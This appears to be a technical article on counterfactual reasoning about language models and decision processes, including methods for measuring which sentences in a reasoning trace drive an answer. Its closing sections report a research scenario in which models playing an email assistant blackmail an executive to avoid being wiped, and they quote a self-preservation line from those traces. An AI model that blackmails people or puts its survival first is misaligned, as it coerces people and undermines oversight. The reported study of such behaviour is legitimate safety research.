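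In the first version of the case, nobody diagnosed the cancer before she died. The probability that screening would have saved her is above 0.85 in every compatible model, and its lower and upper limits are at most about 10 percentage points apart. Requiring stability narrows the gap to about 5 points. Requiring instead that better care never leads to a worse outcome narrows it to about 1 point.

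In the second version, doctors found the cancer one step before her death and began treatment. A treated patient with invasive cancer has about a 1% chance of dying in a given step, compared with 15% for an undiagnosed one, so her death suggests an unusually aggressive cancer. The lower limit is close to 0, and the limits are far apart unless one adds assumptions. Simulating new patients with full screening gives a survival probability close to 1 in both versions, because it doesn't use the evidence her death provides about her cancer.

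### Bounds over every compatible model

Haugh and Singal's calculations took up to about two hours for histories of ten steps. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives formulas for doing such calculations quickly when the states are visible.

For example, suppose the noise has 100 equally likely values, of which 80 lead to the outcome observed after the real action and 70 lead to a good outcome after the alternative action. Between 50 and 70 values must then belong to both groups. Since we know the noise was one of the 80, the chance that the alternative would have gone well is between 50/80 and 70/80, or 0.625 and 0.875.

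For a whole decision process, the calculation starts as an optimization:

1. List every response pattern, meaning every way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. The noise can only switch between these patterns, just as it could only switch between four in the yes/no example.
2. Give each pattern a probability, so that together they reproduce all the transition probabilities.
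3. Among all the ways of doing this, find those that make the counterfactual probability smallest and largest.

The list of patterns is usually too long to write out. Three states and two actions give 729 patterns, and ten states and four actions give 10⁴⁰. But Lally and colleagues prove that the limits depend only on the transition probabilities of the observed state-action pair and the imagined one, so a short formula can replace the optimization.

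Without further assumptions, the limits are often 0 and 1. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the observed outcome can't be less likely in the imagined run than in a fresh one, and an outcome that could have happened in the real run but didn't can't be more likely.

The Gumbel-max model violates the second part. In the paper's example, state 0 leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and state 1 leads to states 0 and 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The system moved from state 0 to state 1. The model gives a probability of 0.65 that the system would have moved to state 2 if it had started in state 1, even though it could have moved to state 2 in the real run and didn't.

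Under the new requirement, the probabilities must be exactly 0.4 and 0.6, because neither may rise and they have to add up to 1. These values may well be more sensible than 0.65, but the requirement is a strong assumption, since it means that we learn nothing about the imagined step from the real one. With no assumptions, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Anyone with reason to doubt the two requirements can use a version of the formulas without them.

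Lally and colleagues use the limits for every step to build a decision process with a range for each probability, then compute the policy with the best worst-case reward. They compare it with the policy that looks best under Gumbel-max. The table shows the worst-case value of each policy and the average gap between the limits in five test environments. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a grid with dangerous squares. Reward scales differ between environments.

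| Environment | Gap, no assumptions | Gap, stability only | Gap, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
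| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

Stability hardly narrows the gaps. The table understates its effect somewhat, because the averages leave out outcomes that are impossible in the imagined run, including those that stability rules out. Even so, most of the precision of a Gumbel-max answer seems to come from picking one model out of many, and much less from stability, which people cite as the reason for picking that model.

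The robust policy has the better worst case because that is what it maximizes. The size of the difference is more informative, especially for sepsis. For a sepsis history that ended in catastrophe, however, the Gumbel-max policy earned more on average. Gumbel-max also came close to the true value when the researchers used counterfactuals only to estimate a policy's average reward, as it should for an average over many runs.

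Uncertainty also builds up over a run. Suppose a task succeeds only if five steps in a row go well, and each step's probability of going well is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. If the noise is independent from step to step, the probability that the task succeeds is between 0.6⁵ and 0.9⁵, or about 0.08 and 0.59. The run could therefore be very likely to fail or somewhat more likely than not to succeed, even though each step is more likely than not to go well.

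### When the probabilities are estimates

All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates from a limited number of runs. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend their earlier formulas to probabilities known only to lie within a range.

In the example with 100 noise values, suppose we know only that the first probability is between 0.75 and 0.85 and the second is between 0.65 and 0.75. The range for the counterfactual probability then widens from 0.625–0.875 to about 0.53–1. If the estimated ranges contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual limits hold with at least 90% confidence. The method assumes we know which transitions are possible, and it keeps the stability and monotonicity requirements.

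More data removes only part of the uncertainty. The best policy in the more predictable GridWorld has a true value of 333. The table shows the average bounds on its counterfactual value.

| Simulated runs used to estimate the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

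Even exact probabilities leave a gap of 138, which no amount of further data can close.

The same paper looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given expected reward in every compatible model. In one GridWorld run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoids the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them reach the goal. Changing two lets more than 60% reach it. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appear to be enough, so a user who relied on it might change one action when the run needed two changes.

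### Changing the instruction to a controller

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* combines recorded agent noise and assumed environment noise in one system. An operator tells a language model in plain words how to configure a 5G base station. The model turns the request into settings, such as the number of users and the rule for sharing capacity between them. The network runs with these settings, and the model writes a report from the resulting measurements. The operator then asks what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

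The system answers in four steps:

1. It runs the language model on the new request with the token noise saved from the original run, which gives new settings.
2. It infers the network's noise from the original settings and measurements. A neural network, trained on many runs of a simulator, estimates which noise values could have produced them.
3. It runs the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise.
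4. It has the language model write a new report from the result, again with the original token noise.

In the experiments, the "real" network was a detailed emulator, and the simulator was a simpler version of it. The researchers could therefore get the true counterfactual by running the emulator on the new request with the same random seed. Their system's average error for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the emulator and 0.33 for a fresh run on the simulator. A simplified model of the network with the right noise was thus more accurate than the "real" network with new noise. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the system's report closest to the true one in 92 of 100 cases.

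The system can also produce a set of reports that usually contains at least one good match for the true counterfactual. It generates candidates one at a time, discards those that are poor or repetitive, and stops once it has a good enough one. The researchers tune these rules on 150 examples to guarantee that, with high probability, the share of sets without a good match stays below a chosen limit.

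These results assume that the network's noise is independent of the operator's request and keeps its value when the settings change, and that the simulator uses the noise in much the same way as the real network does. The guarantee also requires examples with known counterfactuals, which a live network can't supply because nobody can rerun the same radio interference with different settings. An operator could tune the rules on an emulator, but the guarantee would then apply to the emulator and to its definition of what counts as the same randomness. Even in an emulator, if the operator requests ten users instead of five, the random numbers may be used in a different order, so the same seed may not produce the same radio conditions.

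## Treating a language model's chance as irreducible

The methods so far all represent a system's randomness with noise variables, so each had to assume how the same noise would have acted in a run that never took place. Beckers proposes leaving the noise variables out. If a language model answers yes with probability 0.3, he treats that probability as the whole mechanism, and no hidden variable determines which runs get a yes. We then only have to send the model a different prompt to find out what it might have answered.

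### Mechanisms that are probabilities

A nondeterministic causal model has three parts:

- a set of variables
- a graph without loops, whose arrows run to each variable from its direct causes
- for each variable, the probabilities of its values given the values of its direct causes

An ordinary structural causal model is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1 and only the variables that come from outside are random.

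In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes have the same values in the imagined run as in the real one. If any of them differs, we draw the variable's value afresh from its usual probabilities given the causes' imagined values. Beckers's reason is that we learn from the real run only what the actual causes produced on that occasion, not what other causes would have produced.

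*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) gives the example of an untreated patient who didn't recover. In an ordinary structural causal model, this patient's noise determines whether she would have recovered with treatment, even if nobody can find out. In a nondeterministic model, she might or might not have recovered, and there is no further fact to discover. The philosopher David Lewis criticized the idea of a single counterfactual outcome in 1973, and Dawid made it one of the main targets of his attack on counterfactuals.

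Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, presents his rule as a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that a causal model should contain only variables that stand for something real, and with Pearl that counterfactuals are still meaningful. The rule requires a strong condition he calls causal completeness, which means that the model leaves out nothing that affects any of its variables. We can rarely be sure that a model of a patient meets this condition, but Beckers thinks we can be sure for systems we have built ourselves, such as computer programs, including AI systems.

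### Why a different prompt gets a fresh answer

In a language model, the direct causes of each token are the prompt and all the tokens generated before it. Suppose the model answered the real prompt x with y, and we ask about another prompt x*.

1. The only cause of the answer's first token is the prompt. The prompt has changed, so we draw this token from the model's probabilities after x*.
2. The causes of the second token are the prompt and the first token. Even if the first token happens to come out the same as before, the prompt is still different, so we draw the second token afresh too.
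3. The same goes for every later token, because the prompt is among the causes of each one.
4. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, and it is exactly the probability that the model gives this answer when someone sends it x*.

In symbols, P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*), where P* is the counterfactual probability. The actual answer y has dropped out.

The proof requires the whole prompt, including where it ends, to count as a cause. Otherwise, if "Think carefully" were removed from the end of a prompt, the rule would put the same two words back, because the earlier text would be unchanged.

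In the example from the start, the model outputs yes with probability 0.3 when the prompt ends in "Think carefully" and 0.5 when it doesn't. If a run with those words produced a yes, the chance of a yes without them is 0.5, the same answer the independent-noise model gave. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proves that deterministic and nondeterministic models of one cause and one effect allow exactly the same combinations of actual and counterfactual outcomes. The assumption of completeness therefore narrows the range of possible answers from 0 to 1, because it makes the answers to different prompts independent of each other; dropping the noise variable alone doesn't narrow it. A deterministic model with a separate, independent noise variable for every possible text so far would reproduce Beckers's model exactly. His proposal is best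 seen as an argument for that choice of noise over Gumbel noise.

The rule also covers edits to the answer. If we change "blue" to "purple" in "My favorite color is blue", the tokens before the edit keep their causes, so they stay the same. Every later token has a changed cause, so we resample it in the ordinary way, whereas Chatzi and colleagues' replay tends to keep the original wording.

This is convenient for anyone who uses a model over the internet, because it doesn't require access to the sampler. It also works with top-k and top-p sampling, since the rule uses whatever probabilities the finished system has. Users can even test how well a model predicts its own behavior by asking what it would have answered to another prompt, then sending that prompt many times and comparing the results with its prediction.

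All three levels of Pearl's hierarchy now give the same numbers for a changed prompt. Beckers points out that the questions still differ, because a counterfactual is about what might have happened on one past occasion and an observation is about what did happen.

### Is the sampler part of the model?

Convenience doesn't make the rule correct, and Beckers argues for it by rejecting two alternatives.

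One option is to model the machine literally, with its pseudo-random number generator and seed. The answer can then depend on irrelevant details such as the day of the week. He contrasts this with computer scientists' usual practice of defining the meaning of a program that uses random numbers by the probabilities of its outputs, ignoring how the machine draws the numbers. He thinks we should read a language model the same way, as its designers intended.

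The other alternative is the Gumbel-max sampler. He objects that its users treat the sampler inconsistently. They put it inside the causal model, as the literal reading does, but they also replace one sampler with another as if the language model stayed the same, which makes sense only if the sampler isn't part of the language model.

Ravfogel and colleagues claim to generate "true string counterfactuals", and Chatzi and colleagues say that the Gumbel-max model solves the problem of non-identifiability. Both groups also concede that stability isn't appropriate for every purpose. Beckers concludes that they are asking what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original, rather than offering a general account of what counterfactuals mean. This describes the method fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with Ravfogel and colleagues' claim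 that their counterfactuals are "true".

Someone who wants to explain an answer often looks for a small change to the prompt that would have changed the answer a lot. A method that favours answers close to the original makes such changes harder to find.

The objection that researchers have swapped the sampler is strongest when they infer Gumbel noise for a text that a different sampler produced. It is much weaker when the operator already uses a Gumbel-type sampler, such as vLLM's standard routine, because then the researchers haven't replaced it.

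Recorded noise is a bigger difficulty for Beckers. When an operator saves the state of the random number generator, that state is a physical fact that helped cause the answer. By the standards of *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, it is a realistic variable, and a causal model that omits it is incomplete. So completeness holds for the idealized language model but not for the machine that runs it. This needn't matter to a user who asks what the language model would have said, since the user doesn't care about the generator. But an engineer with the saved state can ask what this machine would have produced from the same state with another prompt. That question also has a definite answer, which Beckers's rule doesn't give.

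### Stability without noise variables

Beckers shows how to add stability, for those who want it, without bringing back the noise. He uses what he calls a selection function, which takes a variable's actual value, its actual causes and its imagined causes, and returns a set of permitted values. The set always includes the actual value, and includes only that value if the imagined causes match the actual ones. We then draw from the usual probabilities, restricted to that set.

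The stable selection function permits only the actual value and any value whose probability rose by a larger factor than the actual value's did. In Beckers's first example, a variable Y has 1,000 equally likely values, whether its cause X is 0 or 1. In the actual run, X was 0 and Y was 1. If X had been 1, the plain rule would give each value of Y a chance of 1 in 1,000. Under the stable selection function, Y would certainly still have been 1, because changing X doesn't raise the probability of any other value.

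His second example is the three-state process that Lally and colleagues used to show that Gumbel-max violates their monotonicity requirement. X is the starting state and Y is the next state. In the real run, X was 0 and Y was 1. Each cell lists the probabilities that Y is 0, 1 and 2.

| X in the imagined run | Usual probabilities | Gumbel-max | Beckers's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the real run | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
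| 1 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.35, 0, 0.65 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Here the plain rule is stable without any selection function, yet Gumbel-max gives different numbers when X is 1. Because the value 1 won the real race between waiting times, the values 0 and 2 must have had longer waits. We should therefore expect both to finish later in the imagined race than we otherwise would, but the delay is smaller for 2, because its probability doubled while that of 0 rose by only a third. Beckers objects that nothing in the observation justifies this shift towards 2. The observation would justify it in a system that really ran such a race, but he is right that stability doesn't require it in any other system.

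In the earlier example of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the observed token has an 11.7% chance in a fresh run. Gumbel-max raises that chance to 47%, while the stable selection function raises it to just 11.9% because it excludes only the third token.

Selection functions can give counterfactual answers that don't average to the correct probability, a flaw Beckers doesn't discuss. Suppose 30% of many runs with "Think carefully" gave a yes, and we ask what would have happened without those words. The stable selection function keeps every yes, because yes became more likely. For every no, it permits both answers, so half of those runs switch to yes. The result is that 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the runs would have given a yes, but the model answers yes only 50% of the time when the prompt lacks those words. This error can't occur in a structural causal model, because its counterfactuals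 for individual runs always average to its interventional probabilities. Beckers describes selection functions as adding a deliberate bias for a particular task. The bias may be harmless for finding explanations, but it makes selection functions unsuitable for estimating the average effect of a prompt.

### One changed comma

Under the plain rule, the model is certain to repeat its actual answer if the imagined prompt is identical to the real one, but the actual answer no longer matters if the prompts differ by even one comma. Suppose the comma raises the probability of yes from 0.500 to 0.501. The chance that an observed yes would have stayed a yes then falls from 1 to 0.501, which is odd because the comma made yes more likely. With shared noise and a stable sampler, that chance would stay at 1.

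Beckers can reply that the comma is part of the network's input, so every later token has a changed cause. But in the example with 1,000 values, X makes no difference to the probabilities of Y, yet changing X means drawing Y afresh, only because the graph has an arrow from X to Y. Without the arrow, Y would certainly have kept its value. The two graphs give the same predictions for every observation and every experiment. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, accepts that only a counterfactual statement, not an experiment, can reveal the arrow in a case like this. So his approach also contains an untestable assumption, in the arrows instead of the noise.

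We can at least look inside a language model and confirm that the network processes the comma. It is much less clear whether that is a good reason to treat the imagined run as entirely unconnected to the real one.

### Hidden causes and states that recur

The simple rule can also fail because the causal model leaves out a cause. Suppose a provider secretly runs two versions of a language model and sends half of all requests to each. For either of two prompts, the first version says yes 90% of the time and the second says yes 10% of the time. Each prompt gets a yes half the time overall, so when one prompt gets a yes, the simple rule gives a 0.5 chance that the other would have gotten one too. But a yes makes it 90% likely that the first version answered, so the chance that the same version would have said yes to the other prompt is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Beckers's rule gives this answer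 if the causal model includes the version, but a user who doesn't know about the two versions can't include it.

Watson and Beckers calculate limits for cases with hidden causes. One of their assumptions, the margin condition, is that no hidden circumstance makes an outcome nearly certain. Suppose we know only that each prompt gets a yes half the time, that the routing ignores the prompt, and that no hidden setting makes either answer more than 90% likely. The chance in question then lies between 0.18 and 0.82, instead of between 0 and 1. No deterministic model can satisfy the margin condition, because fixing the values of its hidden variables makes every outcome certain.

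In a Markov decision process, the rule no longer reduces to a fresh run, even with no hidden causes. The proof worked because every token depends on the whole prompt, but here the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an imagined run can rejoin the real one. For example, a robot might have a 10% chance of slipping on an icy bridge. In the real run, it took the northern path, reached the bridge at step 5 and slipped. If the southern path would also have brought it to the bridge at step 5, the rule implies that it would certainly have slipped there too. If the southern path is one step longer, the robot's crossing is a new event, and its chance of slipping is again 10%.

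The same reasoning applies to the web search that timed out during an agent's run. If the search depends only on the query, and the imagined agent sends the same query at the same step, the search times out again. If the agent sends a different query, the outcome is drawn again. Beckers leaves open which selection functions would suit Markov processes.

Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, combine hidden causes with irreducible chance. They use the sepsis simulator, with diabetes as a hidden cause that stays the same throughout a patient's history. Everything else that the visible state and treatment don't determine counts as irreducible chance. Their method works as follows:

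1. Hide each vital sign in turn and measure how much this changes the odds of the next state.
2. Assume that the hidden cause matters no more than the most influential vital sign.
3. Find the treatment policy with the best worst-case result under that assumption.

They tried this on ten histories of diabetic patients and ten of other patients, with rewards ranging from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. The new policies improved the discounted total reward by an average of 7.4 for the diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others, while the worst-case calculation had predicted changes of 3.4 and −0.5. The results varied between histories by at least as much as the average gain. The original treatments were also easy to improve on, because the simulated doctor had chosen at random half the time. The experiment shows that the method is workable, but it gives little evidence that the method is better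 than the Gumbel-max approach, because it didn't test that approach.

### A coin that has already landed

In 2000, before Beckers's work, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern suggested allowing causal laws with more than one possible outcome, in a closing remark that called the extension straightforward. According to Fausto Barbero's *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, nobody seems to have taken up the idea for the next two decades. Halpern and Spencer Peters then developed a much more general framework, which drops the equations and lists the possible outcomes of each intervention, but loses the connection between the results of related interventions. The philosopher Tomasz Wysocki kept the causal laws but had them list possible outcomes without probabilities, since we often know what could happen without knowing how likely it is.

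Barbero's logic is the closest to Beckers's, but they disagree about cases like the following. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads. Beckers counts "if Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" as true, because she did toss it and it landed heads. Barbero does not, because an intervention that makes her toss the coin could produce tails.

Barbero defends his answer with a story in which the Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg. The coin lands heads, so there is peace. He argues that anyone who used Beckers's counterfactual to make policy would conclude that tossing coins is a safe way to conduct diplomacy. Beckers objects to this reading of the coin example because a claim about what would happen if Alice tossed the coin again is a prediction about another toss. He also points out that researchers in causal inference treat as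 fundamental his principle that imagining what actually happened should change nothing.

Beckers seems right about what the sentence means, and Barbero is right about what a government should use. For a language model, Barbero's question is what we would get if we sent the same prompt again, and the answer is a new sample. Beckers's question is what the model would have said if we had sent the prompt we actually sent, and the answer is the output we already have. They can agree on both answers. For any other prompt, the two questions have the same answer.

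### What counts as a cause

Nondeterministic models also change judgements of actual causation, or whether one particular event caused another. In a deterministic model, an outcome depends on an event if some alternative to the event would certainly have changed the outcome. For nondeterministic models, Beckers requires only that some alternative might have changed it.

This isn't enough for cases with a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Beckers deals with this by removing arrows from the graph and replacing their influence with chance. If we remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle, the bottle certainly shatters if Suzy hits it, and may or may not shatter if she doesn't. It might then have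 survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's doesn't, because no permitted removal of arrows makes the shattering depend on his throw.

The definition is far too broad when applied to a language model. At any temperature above 0, and without top-k or top-p sampling, every token has some probability of appearing. If any word of the prompt had been different, any token of the answer might have been different too. Every word and punctuation mark in the prompt is therefore an actual cause of every token in the answer, so the definition can't help someone find the sentence that caused a mistake. It depends only on whether an outcome is possible, and Beckers leaves a version with probabilities to future work. In the meantime, it is more informative to measure how far each change to the text shifts the probabilities of the answer, which we can estimate by running the model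 again.

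## Measuring which sentences of a reasoning trace matter

Many recent language models, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. This working is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. People who want to know why a model gave an answer can look for the sentences in the trace that led to it, but the trace is only one random sample. Another run on the same question may produce different working and a different answer.

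Reading many traces doesn't show which sentences matter either. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. To find out what effect a sentence has, we have to change it and see what the model writes next.

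### Why editing a single trace can mislead

The simplest test is to rewrite one sentence and let the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with a thought that contradicts it, an intervention written as do(sₖ = s′ₖ). *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6. An unchanged answer does not prove that the original sentence didn't matter.

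The model may instead have repaired the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to traces from nine open models, including inserting a paraphrase, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph of Wikipedia. They edited each trace at five points and sampled eight continuations after each edit. For most models and edits, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem, though early edits did more harm. Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became more common right after an edit and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

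These repairs took extra reasoning that the final answer doesn't show. The Wikipedia paragraph made traces 1.5 to 2.7 times as long in seven of the models, and more than seven times as long in the other two. The researchers also used only problems that all nine models had solved, so a model that discarded a bad step had a good chance of solving the problem again.

Models recover from inserted errors less reliably on harder questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct traces from the model Gemma-2-9B. The continuation ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without edits was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning constrains the answer more when the task is hard.

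Chance could explain part of this rise if the continuations were sampled. A model that is often wrong gets more of its right answers by luck, so it would sometimes fail even when continuing from the unedited step. The failed continuations reused more of the inserted wording than the successful ones, so the inserted errors probably caused some of the failures. The failure rate of continuations from the unedited step would show how much of the rise is due to chance.

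Deleting a sentence has the same weakness as rewriting it, since the model can generate the missing idea later. Inserting text has a further weakness, because the model might hardly ever write that text itself. Jia and Mu acknowledge this about their own edits, one of which gives the answer as "clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". A model's reaction to such a sentence is weak evidence about the sentences it normally writes.

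### Redrawing the trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement itself. For a sentence Sᵢ, their method works as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers A.
2. Keep only the text before Sᵢ and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence T and ends in an answer A′.
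3. Discard the continuations from step 2 in which T means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The importance of the sentence is

D[p(A′ | T ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from" and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It adds up p′ × log(p′/p) over all answers, where p′ is an answer's probability without the sentence and p its probability with it. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% of the time with a different one. The importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. Identical distributions give 0. The measure doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt.

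A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are similar in meaning. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at temperature 0.6. They chose ten maths problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that go back on an earlier step, had the largest effect on the answer. Sentences that recall facts or calculate had less effect, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. The pattern was similar for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

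An older method stops the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. It ranks calculations first because it credits them for the effect of an earlier decision to calculate. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which wrongly counts the leading zero. Its chance of eventually reaching the right answer, 19, fell until sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The older method misses this turning point because the model has to answer before it has done the conversion.

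The same continuations show how a sentence affects a later sentence F:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Sᵢ replaced by some T ≉ Sᵢ).

Sentence F counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence whose similarity to F is above 0.8. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A later sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of rechecking the hundreds place by 0.22.

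### An average over fresh continuations

Bogdan and colleagues call their measure "counterfactual importance", but in Pearl's terms it is interventional. It holds fixed the text before the sentence, sets the sentence, and averages over fresh noise for everything that follows. The distribution with the sentence is P(A | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, do(Sᵢ = sᵢ)). This describes all the runs that could follow from the same opening, not how this particular trace would have continued under the same token noise, though Beckers would reply that a fresh draw is the right counterfactual anyway.

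In the earlier example, a sentence raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, and the trace containing it reached the right answer. By Tian and Pearl's limits, the chance that this trace would have failed without the sentence is between 50% and 75%, and more resampling cannot narrow that range.

Step 3 selects continuations by their first sentence, which is an outcome of the draw. This kind of selection often causes bias, but it causes little here because, once the opening is fixed, T depends only on fresh noise, and the later tokens use separate noise. Continuations that begin with T therefore have the same distribution as those we would get by inserting T.

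The selection changes the question from "What if the model had tried this step again?" to "What if it had written something different here?" Suppose 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea and the other five all lead to a wrong answer. The sentence then gets a high importance score, even though trying the step again would almost never have changed the answer.

The similarity score may also miss differences that matter. It could easily rate "the total is 187" and "the total is 178" as nearly the same, and step 3 would then discard the replacements that change a calculation. This might partly explain why calculations seem unimportant.

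### How much 100 draws can show

If an answer appears in a proportion p of n independent draws, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, so a 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. A comparison is less precise because it uses two estimated proportions, and discarding replacement sentences that are similar to the original leaves fewer draws for one of them.

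| Draws with the sentence | Draws left without it | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.071 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 50 | 0.087 | ±17 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.166 | ±32 points |

Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable when fewer than ten replacements differ in meaning. The effect of 0.39 above is much larger than the likely error, but they also list an effect of 0.06, which could easily be noise. If none of the 144 sentences in a trace had any effect, about seven would still appear significant at the 5% level.

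The estimates for neighbouring sentences also share samples. The continuations that keep sentence 12 are the same ones that replace sentence 13, so an unlucky batch makes sentence 12 look harmful and sentence 13 look helpful. A sudden dip followed by a recovery may therefore be due to chance, and it is worth drawing a second batch before trying to explain it.

Another option is to study many traces with few resamples per sentence. For the job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a CV and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. On one CV, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of a yes by 4.9 percentage points, probably because it focused the rest of the trace on the interview decision rather than on whom to hire. One resample gives almost no information about a single sentence's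 effect, but the average over a large group can be fairly precise.

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence trace 100 times requires 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs much less computation and generates no new text. It removes one sentence at a time from the finished trace and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes, which takes only about one pass through the model per sentence. This measures how strongly the given text depends on its earlier parts, but it can't show what the model would have written instead.

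### Ideas that come back

In Bogdan and colleagues' method, the model can still return to a replaced idea later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many redraws it takes to get rid of an idea for good, a number they call resilience:

1. Redraw the trace from the sentence onward.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count and redraw from the new sentence. Otherwise, stop.

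They also compute a stricter version of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

They tested both measures on a blackmail scenario. The model plays a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 p.m. For each of four open models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four redraws. Their importance was only about 0.001–0.003.

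With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of that size means a shift of 2–4 percentage points. Two batches of 100 draws from the same distribution would typically show an importance of about 0.01 by chance alone, unless one outcome is rare. So the measured effect can't be distinguished from no effect.

Sentences that state a plan had a larger effect, but this result is less secure because the stricter measure selects traces by what happens later. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail with or without a sentence proposing it, and every trace that ends in blackmail states the plan again at some point. Keeping only the traces that never restate the plan leaves no blackmail, so a sentence with no effect appears to have a large one. It is safer to read the stricter measure as the effect of keeping an idea out of the whole trace.

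Self-preservation may still influence the model's choice even though sentences about it have only a small effect. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout, and they could push the model towards blackmail whether or not it writes about survival. Macar and colleagues also say their result isn't definitive, because the text may not match what happens inside the model.

### Hand-written and resampled edits

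The same researchers tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that express doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. Some were hand-written, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the original model. They got the rest by sampling many candidates from the original model at the point of insertion and keeping those with the intended meaning. They call these resampled edits on-policy and the others off-policy.

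Off-policy edits barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while resampled edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The table shows how often an edit had no visible effect on the text immediately after it, including in a whistleblowing scenario and on maths problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
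| Hand-written | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

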